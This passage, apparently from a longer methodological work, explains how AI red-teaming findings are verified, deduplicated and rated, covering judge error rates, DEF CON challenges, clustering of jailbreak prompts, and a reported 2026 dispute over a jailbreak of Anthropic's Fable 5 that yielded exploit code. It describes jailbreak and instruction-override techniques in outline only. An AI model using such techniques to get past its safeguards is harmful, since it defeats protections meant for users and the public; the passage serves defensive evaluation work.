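Noumi and colleagues estimate that simple pattern-matching judges flag about 90% of successful attempts and about 30% of failed ones, and they take 5% as a realistic success rate. These are rough figures, not measurements. At those rates, a judge reviewing 1,000 attempts would flag 45 of the 50 that succeeded and 285 of the 950 that failed. Only 45 of the 330 flags, or about 14%, would be real, and the apparent success rate would be 33% instead of 5%.

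With a false-positive rate of 0.01 and everything else unchanged, the judge would wrongly flag only nine or ten attempts, and about 83% of its flags would be real. Improving the sensitivity would help much less. Even if the judge caught all 50 successes, only 15% of its flags would be real if its false-positive rate stayed at 0.3.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often attacks on the model succeed. If half of all attempts succeeded, 75% of the flags from the judge with a false-positive rate of 0.3 would be correct. If only 0.5% succeeded, 1.5% of its flags would be. So a judge that worked well on an easily broken model can become almost useless as the developer makes the model safer.

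One remedy is to pass every flag to a second judge. If that judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, it keeps about 38 of the 45 real failures and 28 or 29 of the 285 false flags. This raises the share of true flags from 14% to 57%, but the second judge also discards about seven real failures. The calculation assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. Noumi and colleagues warn that two judges that prompt the same underlying model tend to make mistakes on the same replies, in which case the second adds little. They recommend a different developer's model, a different kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first judge can't get wrong in the same way.

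Another source of error is attempts that the judge can't score, for example because the provider blocked the reply or it arrived cut off. Many red-teaming programs record these as failed attacks. Noumi and colleagues expect that the attack was working in a disproportionate share of these cases, so counting them as failed would hide some of the most serious failures and make the model look safer than it is. They don't measure how often this happens, but their solution, reporting unscoreable attempts separately, takes almost no extra work.

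Could a team skip the manual check and correct the total mathematically? The expected share of flagged attempts is ps + (1 − p)f, which rearranges to

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If the judge flags 33% of outputs and has a false-positive rate of 30%, correcting for its errors gives the true failure rate of 5%. But if the false-positive rate were really 32%, the corrected figure would be 1.7%. When most flags are false, a small mistake about the judge's error rate can therefore change the result by a factor of three, so it is safer to read the flagged outputs.

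A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks really succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the second. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made such mistakes with other models. Anyone comparing two assistants should therefore check a sample of flags from each, rather than rely on the judge's overall accuracy.

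### Does it happen again?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Suppose a prompt causes a failure 5% of the time. Someone who repeats it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failure, and it takes 59 repeats to bring that chance below 5%. A few unsuccessful repeats are therefore weak evidence that a logged failure wasn't real. It seems better to keep the finding and record how often it recurred than to delete it.

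Repeated sampling can also show that a jailbreak adds less than its inventor claimed. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of the 160 prompts mentioned above without using any jailbreak. They used a small Llama 2 model, set to choose its words very randomly. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The original study had reported 31% from a single try, although with different settings and a different judge. A jailbreak that works once in 50 tries may therefore be no better than asking plainly 50 times.

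The randomness setting used for the repeats also matters. In another experiment, on 100 prompts, the average chance that a single reply would succeed stayed around 20% across all but the most random settings. But as the researchers increased the randomness, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded became more likely to. A developer who repeats a reported attack at a different setting might see no failure and wrongly conclude that the red teamer made a mistake.

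### How DEF CON judged submissions

In 2023, the organisers wanted single examples of bad behaviour. Participants chose from 21 challenges in 50-minute sessions and submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had met one. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give these totals:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 |
| Conversations | 17,469 |
| Submitted for grading | 6,384 |
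| Accepted | 2,702 |

The judges accepted 42.3% of the conversations that participants submitted believing they had succeeded. (The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals.) Reporters can easily confuse the number submitted with the number accepted. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, for example, gives 2,702 as the number of submissions.

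Judges accepted 76% of submissions for getting a model to do faulty maths, 61% for inventing geography and 45% for legal misinformation. The differences may partly reflect how easy each harm was to demonstrate. The organisers had designed several challenges to make grading simpler. In one, participants had to obtain a credit card number that the organisers had hidden in the system, so the judges knew the right answer. Several of the misinformation challenges required that a judge could check the facts on Wikipedia. Grading was still a lot of work. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that there were seven judges, which works out to more than 900 submissions each.

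The 2024 event required much more of a report. Its 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the judges assessed each for significance, evidence and consistency with the model's documentation. A report earned a bounty if it led to a change in that documentation, as the judges explained beforehand in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*. The documentation described much of the model's behaviour in percentages, such as refusing at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so one toxic answer didn't contradict it.

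Most reports were returned to participants at the first stage of review, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure. Participants found this frustrating, so the judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. They then reassessed every report and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged people to mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and the judges stopped paying the smaller bounty for jailbreaks after the first day. They paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available, but the bounties varied too much in size to calculate an acceptance rate comparable with 2023 from that total.

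CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* is an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission. He asked OLMo to summarise laws that don't exist, and it made up their contents. His first version had eight prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded. The judges liked it but wanted 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more. They wanted repeated trials to show that a reply wasn't a fluke, and varied prompts to show that the weakness wasn't limited to one wording. They also began to require English because they had struggled to grade replies in Japanese and Korean. Another participant, Farley, writes in *GRT2 Review* that he lost out on one report because he ran out of time to count his prompts and add the statistics.

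The 2024 standard seems sensible for deciding whether a model's documentation is wrong. But it would be too strict as a general test of whether a failure is real, because a single set of working weapon instructions matters even if the model almost always refuses.

### Assistants A and B after checking

Now suppose that reviewers check the flags of our two invented assistants. They confirm 48 of A's 60 and 18 of B's 20.

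| | Attempts | Flagged outputs | Verified findings | Flags confirmed | Verified findings per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1,000 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Assistant B | 250 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 7.2 |

A still has more failures in total, but B now looks worse relative to A than before. B's rate per attempt was a third higher than A's when we counted flags, and it is 50% higher when we count verified findings. The difference between the shares of flags confirmed, 80% for A and 90% for B, could easily be chance, as two more rejections would have brought B down to 80%.

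The judges' false-positive rates appear to be low. If the judges missed no real successes, they wrongly flagged 12 of the 952 unsuccessful attempts on A and 2 of the 232 on B, about 1% each. But the reviewers read only the flagged outputs, so we don't know the judges' sensitivity, and some of the 940 unflagged attempts on A and 230 on B may have succeeded.

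## Merging duplicate findings

Reviewers have confirmed 48 findings against assistant A and 18 against assistant B, but many of these are repeats. To count distinct failures, the teams need a rule for merging findings. The bookshop example used technique and goal, but there are other options.

### Six rules and nine findings

Suppose the bookshop tests its assistant again and confirms nine findings, in each of which the assistant named the culprit in either the lighthouse novel or the orchard novel. A *template* is a fixed wording with a blank. Here, the red teamer fills the blank with a novel's title.

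| Finding | Goal | Technique | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lighthouse | Role-play | Template X |
| 2 | Lighthouse | Role-play | Template X, identical to 1 |
| 3 | Orchard | Role-play | Template X |
| 4 | Lighthouse | Role-play | New wording |
| 5 | Lighthouse | Role-play | New wording |
| 6 | Lighthouse | Other language | Template Y |
| 7 | Orchard | Other language | Template Y |
| 8 | Lighthouse | Other language | New wording |
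| 9 | Orchard | Quiz with answers | New wording |

The owner traces the nine findings to two weaknesses. The developer taught the assistant to refuse only direct questions, so role-play and the quiz worked, and only in English, so other languages worked. One filter that holds back any reply containing a culprit's name would stop all nine.

| Merge findings that share | Distinct failures | Merged groups | Suits |
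|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 | 1–2 | Removing accidental resubmissions |
| Template | 6 | 1–3; 6–7 | Seeing how much of a log came from scripts |
| Technique and goal | 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5; 6, 8 | Reporting which harms attackers can reach, and how |
| Technique | 3 | 1–5; 6–8 | Warning others about a jailbreak |
| Weakness | 2 | 1–5, 9; 6–8 | Deciding what engineers should investigate |
| Repair | 1 | 1–9 | Planning repair work |

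The rules are ordered roughly from narrow to broad, but a broader rule can separate findings that a narrower one merges. For example, findings 1 and 3 share a template but have different goals, so the template rule merges them and the rule that requires matching goals separates them.

If a team merges only identical texts, one idea, such as the crowdworkers' insult template, could account for 520 failures in the log. A broader rule, such as merging by technique, can hide harm. The bookshop's owner considers the orchard spoiler more severe, but she couldn't learn from a list of three techniques that the orchard ending had leaked.

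The count under the repair rule also depends on which repair the developer picks. The name filter stops everything, but it would also block innocent questions about the same characters. If the developer instead taught the assistant to recognise indirect questions, and separately to refuse in other languages, there would be two repairs and therefore two failures.

### Matching the wording

Exact matching is the easiest way to merge duplicates. A program removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and extra spaces, then groups identical texts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) did this with the logs of Tensor Trust, an online game. Players wrote instructions for a language model guarding their account, then tried to get into other accounts with *prompt injections*, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its instructions. The 563,349 attack records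 contained 271,378 distinct texts, so more than half were repeats. Most of these attacks failed, so they are attempts rather than findings, but the merging works the same way.

To catch lightly edited copies, a program can cut each text into every overlapping run of five characters and compare the two sets of runs:

similarity = (runs found in both texts) / (runs found in either text)

This is the *Jaccard similarity*. The word "lighthouse" has six such runs and "lighthouses" has the same six plus one more, so their similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. "Light house" with a space shares only two of eleven distinct runs with "lighthouse", so their similarity is 0.18. In a prompt of several hundred characters, one extra space would hardly change the similarity.

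Chen and colleagues processed the texts in order of first appearance. They added each text to the family whose first text it most resembled, provided the similarity was at least 0.6, and otherwise started a new family with it. The 271,378 texts form nearly 37 billion pairs, so they used a fast method to estimate the similarities. This produced 121,226 families, the largest containing 1,667 texts.

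They also checked the families, which many teams skip. A research assistant who didn't know how the program had grouped the texts compared 160 pairs. In the 130 pairs from within a family, every text read as an edited copy of the other, and 98% of the pairs used the same technique. Another 30 pairs fell into different families at a threshold of 0.6 but into the same one at 0.5. All 30 were edited copies too, but only 73% used the same technique. A lower threshold would therefore suit a team that wants to merge copies, and would cause mistakes for one that wants to merge techniques. (This was one person's judgement on a small sample.)

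Repeats can also come from the list of goals that a test starts with. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, is the best-known case. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes building it by writing 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly giving a model five of them as examples and asking for ten more. A model prompted this way is likely to repeat itself, and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of AdvBench's 520 instructions contain the word "bomb" and that many of those are nearly identical.

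A jailbreak that works on all 24 bomb-making instructions in a 520-instruction benchmark, and on nothing else, has a success rate of 4.6%. If we count those 24 as one goal, it succeeds on one goal out of 497, or 0.2%. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) raises this concern about AdvBench and removes repeats by compressing texts. If two texts compressed together take up little more space than one of them alone, they are probably near-duplicates.

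Other researchers have used shorter lists. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) uses a 50-request subset of AdvBench, partly to avoid duplicates. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful behaviours that were checked for uniqueness, and only 18 come from AdvBench.

### Clustering by meaning

Character matching fails on paraphrases and translations. The usual alternative starts with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program compares two embeddings, a and b, by their *cosine similarity*:

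cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts score much lower. The team then chooses a threshold above which two texts count as the same.

In an invented example with four prompts, P and Q have a similarity of 0.92, Q and R have 0.78, and P and R have 0.70, while S is below 0.5 with all of them. Merging prompts at a threshold of 0.95 leaves four groups, a threshold of 0.9 leaves three, and a threshold of 0.65 leaves two.

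At a threshold of 0.75, the number of groups depends on the grouping procedure. Q is close enough to both P and R, but P and R aren't close enough to each other. If a prompt can join a group by being close to any one member, there are two groups. If every pair in a group must be close enough, there are three. If each prompt is compared only with the first prompt in a group, starting from P gives three groups and starting from Q gives two. A team that reports only "we clustered at 0.75" leaves out the procedure, which can change its count.

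The choice matters in real data as well. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) compared several automated attackers, each of which wrote 1,024 prompts against a small language model, and grouped the successful prompts at a threshold of 0.7. An attacker trained with PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, succeeded 91.7% of the time, but it kept repeating a few attacks that worked, so its successful prompts formed only three groups. The paper's own attacker had almost the same success rate, 92.6%, but its successful prompts formed 134 groups.

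They then regrouped one set of results using their usual method, greedy clustering, and two others, HDBSCAN and Louvain. HDBSCAN finds dense patches of similar prompts and leaves out isolated ones, while Louvain finds closely connected parts of a network of prompts.

| Attacker | Successful prompts | Greedy | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFN, an earlier method | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
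| Jailbreak R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Kwon and colleagues' method | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |

Jailbreak R1 found five times as many different attacks as GFN when counted by greedy clustering, but fewer than half as many when counted by HDBSCAN. Its 79 successes were mostly unlike each other, so they formed few of the dense clusters that HDBSCAN counts. An isolated success may be the most interesting one in a red team's log, so HDBSCAN seems a poor choice for counting distinct failures, though it's useful for finding the themes in a large log.

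The number of clusters can also grow simply because there are more findings. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes an automated attacker with a subtle and an aggressive setting. Its successful requests formed 14 clusters in the subtle setting and 24 in the aggressive one, which had more successes. But the two sets covered a comparable range of harms, and the 24 clusters mostly divided that range more finely.

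Embeddings may also capture differences between prompts other than the attack technique. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, clustered attack templates from several datasets. In six of the ten clusters, only one dataset supplied 15% or more of the templates, and the survey concludes that the clusters reflect how researchers built the datasets. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that prompts with widely spread embeddings may not differ in attack style or kind of risk.

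Comparing only the text of attacks can make different findings look like duplicates. *PHANTOM* (2026) is a dataset of nearly 30,000 attacks on models that read images, built from 7,826 harmful intents. Some of its attacks put the harmful request in the image and reuse the same accompanying text, so their text would look almost 100% alike even when the requests differed. *PHANTOM* leaves one such type out of its redundancy check and, for the attacks it does check, reports the share of repeats at several similarity thresholds. Other teams could usefully report several thresholds too, so that readers can see how much the count depends on the threshold.

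Teams can measure repetition without a threshold. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) divides the average distance between an attacker's prompts for the same goal by the average before training. In one run, this ratio was 0.98 after nine rounds of training and 0.64 after 24. A falling ratio is a useful sign that an attacker has started repeating itself, but it can't be converted into a number of distinct failures.

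### Labelling the technique and the goal

A team that wants to merge by technique and goal can label these directly instead of hoping that an embedding reflects them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) did this with older chat logs, in four steps:

1. The researchers read about 200 jailbreak prompts and wrote definitions of 35 techniques.
2. GPT-4 reduced each of nearly 17,000 prompts to the plain request behind it, which gives the goal.
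3. GPT-4 listed the techniques in each prompt, defining any that were new.
4. A program clustered the definitions at a similarity of 0.75.

The third step produced 105,438 entries, and the fourth grouped them into 5,688 clusters. The researchers clustered the definitions rather than the names because techniques with very different names were often the same.

The prompts came from two collections of chats, which had 2,526 and 3,903 clusters when counted separately. Together they had 5,688, only 741 fewer than the sum. Either the two groups of users shared surprisingly few techniques, or the threshold left many versions of the same technique in separate clusters. The combined count therefore doesn't establish how many distinct ways there are to jailbreak a chatbot.

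The average prompt contained more than six techniques, so it is unclear when two findings use "the same technique". Requiring findings to share every technique leaves nearly every finding unique, while requiring only one shared technique can let a few common ones link most of the log together. It may be better to rerun each prompt with one technique removed at a time, then label the finding with the techniques the prompt needs to work. This takes many runs because a single refusal could be chance.

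*WildTeaming at Scale* also tested whether attackers could find several different successes for the same goal. It gave them 30 attempts and averaged their success at finding one, two, three, four and five attacks with a similarity below 0.75. An attacker that always finds one and never a second therefore scores 20%. Against a model called Vicuna, the attackers did as follows:

| Attacker | Finds at least one success | Average for one to five different successes |
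|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% |

The three methods barely differ in the first column. A developer who wanted a list of different weaknesses would learn very little from AutoDAN after its first success.

Once findings have labels, a team can also measure how evenly they are spread. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system for AI agents, labels each confirmed vulnerability by its consequence, the method of attack and the place where the attacker inserted the text. It then reports the *Gini–Simpson index*, the probability that two findings drawn at random have different labels:

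D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where pᵢ is the share of findings with label i. The bookshop's nine findings use three techniques five, three and one times, so D is 0.57 by technique. Six concern the lighthouse novel and three the orchard novel, so D is 0.44 by goal.

### Microsoft's scheme as a merging key

Microsoft's scheme keeps technique, weakness and impact in separate fields, so a team can merge the same records in different ways for different readers. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the scheme to five case studies, which the table below simplifies.

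| Case | Technique | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images | Jailbreak through the image | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
| Automated scam caller | Jailbreak prompt | Insufficient safety training | Victim loses money or identity |
| Chatbot with a distressed user | Role-play as the user | Improper safety training | Harm to mental health |
| Image generator | Prompts that leave gender open | Model bias | Reinforced stereotypes |
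| Video-processing application | Malicious video file | Server-side request forgery | Unauthorised access |

Merging by impact gives five failures. Merging by weakness gives three, because the first three cases can all be described as poor safety training. That group isn't much use to an engineer, because the cases probably need different fixes. Training a model to resist text hidden in images, for example, probably won't make it more careful with someone who is grieving.

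In the video case, the weakness was an outdated component in the application that let an attacker reach internal resources. The application's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Any other finding that relied on this flaw would clearly have been a duplicate. The weakness field is therefore a good merging key when it names something an engineer could locate, but not when it could describe almost any failure of a language model.

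The scheme also lets an attack have several techniques, weaknesses and impacts, and a weakness have several repairs. In four of the five cases, the first technique listed is access to the model through its ordinary interface. A program that merged findings sharing any technique would merge those four, so the team has to decide which entries must match. For most reports, the main technique and the impact seem a sensible key, with the weakness added once somebody has found it.

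### What software testers found

Software testers had to merge duplicate findings before AI red teams did, and they can sometimes check whether they merged them correctly. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so testers group the crashes automatically.

The popular fuzzer AFL records the jumps each run makes between parts of the code. It treats a crash as new if the run made a jump that no earlier crash had made, or skipped one that all earlier crashes had made. Another common method, *stack hashing*, compares the chains of functions the program was in the middle of running when it crashed, and merges crashes if the last few functions match.

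Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked both methods against the bugs developers later fixed. They collected 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of a small program called cxxfilt, built 812 later versions, and ran every input on every version. When an input stopped causing a crash at a particular version, they attributed the crash to the bug fixed in that version.

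This assumes, as *FuzzerAid* (2022) also states, that two crashes have the same cause if the same minimal patch stops both. Klees and colleagues inspected the fixes and split one large update into five. They also used tools that detect hidden memory errors, so that a bug wouldn't look fixed just because it no longer caused a visible crash.

| Grouping method | "Distinct" crashes | Bugs fixed | Overcount |
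|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage (AFL) | 57,044 | 9 | About 6,300 times |
| Stack hashing, last three functions | 595 | 9 | 66 times |

Coverage grouping merged almost nothing. Stack hashing did far better but still split single bugs into many groups. One bug's 31,103 inputs had 362 different hashes.

It also made the opposite error of grouping different bugs together, with about 16% of the hashes matching more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both of their hashes also matched other bugs. A tester who kept one crash per hash could have discarded both inputs and missed that bug. For a red team, this error is usually worse than splitting one failure in two, which wastes some time, because a wrong merge can hide a severe failure behind a mild one.

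Overcounting can still distort a comparison. Klees and colleagues ran AFL alongside a variant called AFLFast, which found many more "unique" crashes, a difference far too large to be chance. But AFLFast found only slightly more bugs per run, which could have been chance (p = 0.066). A tester who compared the crash counts would have greatly overestimated AFLFast's advantage.

These figures come from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others behave the same way, so they don't justify dividing a red team's count by 66. But the experiment does show that a plausible automatic rule can be wrong by orders of magnitude and in both directions at once.

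Comparing a longer chain of functions merges fewer crashes, just as raising a similarity threshold would. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) reports that some tools therefore compute both a coarse and a fine hash. A red team could similarly publish one count under a narrow merging rule and another under a broad one.

### Why retraining doesn't settle the matter

A language model rarely gets a minimal patch, because training it to refuse one attack adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else. A finding may then disappear because the model learned to resist the technique, became more cautious about the topic, or now refuses more requests in general. Training a model to refuse everything would fix every finding at once, so the repair rule would count them all as one failure.

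Tracing a finding back to its cause is also hard. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that they have little insight into why a prompt produced harmful content or which other prompts might do the same, whereas conventional security flaws can usually be explained.

In an experiment by Kwon and colleagues, the repair rule gives different answers depending on which attack is repaired. They retrained the model under attack to refuse one attacker's prompts, then attacked it again with all the methods. Training the model on prompts from their own method cut GFN's success rate from 94% to 0.03%, so by the repair rule the two methods had found the same failure. But when they trained the model on GFN's prompts instead, their own method still succeeded 22.5% of the time. If the failures were the same, either repair should have stopped both. The prompts from their method probably covered the weaknesses GFN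 found and others besides.

The retrained model's score on a general knowledge test barely fell, from 60.4% to 60.2%. But such a test doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

The best way to check whether a group of findings is a single failure is probably to repair it and see which attacks stop working. A developer could train a copy of the model on half of the findings in the group, then test it on the other half, on findings from other groups, and on harmless requests that resemble the attacks. If the held-out attacks stop working while those from other groups still work and the model still answers the harmless requests, the group behaves like one failure. If attacks from another group also stop working, either the two groups belong together or the repair was too broad. Refusals of the harmless requests would suggest that the repair was too broad. JailbreakBench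 would be a useful source of such requests, since it pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic.

The result of a retraining experiment holds only for the retraining method used, and the experiment costs too much to run on every group of findings. It makes most sense for groups that are large or contain a severe finding. Filters, instructions and connected tools are easier to test, because developers can change one of them without changing the model.

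Tensor Trust offers some evidence that near-identical texts often share a repair. Players who had lost money to an attack often rewrote their defence, and Chen and colleagues found that the success rate of later attacks from the same family fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to attacks from that family on other players. But the researchers compared defenders rather than attack families, so the new defences might have stopped unrelated attacks just as well.

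### One technique, several models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large public competition to attack AI agents. Variants of one strategy, which tries to override the developer's instructions, worked on every model and for every harmful behaviour in the competition. These successes could count as one failure or dozens, depending on the purpose of the count. A researcher cataloguing attacks would record one technique, but each developer has to fix its own models, because another developer's fix does not protect them.

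Success rates can also differ between models. When OpenAI replayed a set of GPT‑Red's attacks on several GPT versions, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT‑5 models. A merged entry with a single success rate would hide this difference. Listing the technique once seems better, with a separate line for each model that shows the success rate and whether the developer has fixed it. The team can then report, for example, one technique affecting four models.

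The case for merging findings across models is stronger when the models share the part that failed. If four products use the same faulty filter, fixing it once helps all four. But when the aim is to compare products, a shared failure should count in full against each one, since the users of each are exposed to it.

### Assistants A and B after merging

Suppose the reviewers of our two invented assistants merge findings that share both technique and goal. A's 48 findings then form 12 distinct failures, which contain 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 findings. B's 18 findings form nine distinct failures. Six of them contain one finding each, and the other three contain 2, 2 and 8.

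| | Attempts | Verified findings | Distinct failures | Findings per failure | Distinct failures per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1,000 | 48 | 12 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Assistant B | 250 | 18 | 9 | 2 | 3.6 |

A had 30 more verified findings than B but has only three more distinct failures. Per attempt, B's rate was 50% higher than A's before merging and is now three times as high. Some of that increase comes from the length of the search. A's team made four times as many attempts, and the longer a team searches, the more often it runs into failures it has already found. (The group sizes also help in estimating what each team missed.)

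Two findings drawn at random show the same failure 14% of the time for A and 24% of the time for B. The rate is higher for B because its largest group contains eight of its 18 findings. B's count of distinct failures still depends more on findings that have no duplicates. If the reviewers were wrong to confirm one of those, B would have eight distinct failures instead of nine, whereas wrongly confirming one finding in A's group of 12 would leave A's count unchanged.

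B's count could also change a lot under another rule. If its six single findings all used one technique that appears in none of its other groups, merging by technique alone would reduce B from nine distinct failures to at most four. The same rule might shrink A's count just as much or not at all, and we can't tell which from the group sizes.

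## Rating the severity of one finding

Assistant A has 12 distinct failures and assistant B has nine, but each failure could be anything from mild rudeness to working attack code, so somebody still has to rate its severity. People can disagree sharply about severity even when they have the same evidence. In June 2026, a disagreement over one jailbreak took Anthropic's newest public model offline for more than two weeks.

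### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and replies.

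Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite these safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called US officials about this on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

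Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), presents the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic says that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

The account also depends on how Anthropic sets its classifiers. They deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this band of requests the *safety margin*, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It then sorts jailbreaks by how far they get:

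- A *minor* jailbreak unblocks requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the core harmful behaviours.
- A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually considers these low to moderate in severity.
- A *universal* jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in the minor group.

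The comparison with weaker models is relevant evidence, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and doesn't say how many tries each model needed or what each was told about where to look. Confirming a flaw in a named file is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. If the weaker models were told where to look and Fable 5 wasn't, the comparison would make the jailbreak look less useful than it was.

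Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but she is an outside expert.

The other side's case is harder to assess because little of it is public. Amazon hasn't explained how severe it thought the finding was. Its spokesman told the Washington Examiner that the company doesn't share details of its discussions with governments (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no further details. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated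 instead of fixing it or pausing access. An administration official said other models weren't a comparable threat because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

These remarks suggest that the two sides were rating different things. Anthropic rated what the jailbreak had produced, which was vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find. The officials seem to have worried about what else it might produce, since the model behind the safeguards could do things that no weaker model could. Testing weaker models on the same vulnerabilities can't show whether the jailbreak also unlocks those abilities. Someone would have to try the jailbreak on much harder tasks.

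Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it doesn't describe how it checked. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provides some outside evidence, reporting that testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 within the scope of their work. But it was published in July, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, so the result may not apply to the version that Amazon tested.

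How the dispute ended doesn't show who was right either. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the export controls implied. But *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added the new safeguards, so officials may never have accepted that the original finding was minor.

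The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic's rating was right, the fix inconveniences its users to prevent a failure that gave attackers almost no advantage.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Developers and governments had no shared scale for such arguments. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been working on with partners including Amazon. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and rates them on four axes.

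| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
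| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in security and is highest when the output would help people who are already experts, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. If a jailbreak takes a very experienced prompter to use but gets the model to write attacks as well as a top security expert, it scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

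A rater works through the axes as follows:

1. Score capability gain. If the score is 0, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS‑0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes.
3. Add the four scores and convert the sum to a provisional level.
4. Raise the level if the sum seems to understate the risk. Never lower it.

The levels are CJS‑0 (none, or informational), CJS‑1 (low), CJS‑2 (medium), CJS‑3 (high) and CJS‑4 (critical). As IT Brief New Zealand notes, only the highest combined scores reach CJS‑4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so a CJS‑4 is much more than twice as bad as a CJS‑2. (This becomes important when a team adds up ratings.)

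Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak may have produced a single output that is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that fixing it will take a long time. Or it may be much more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

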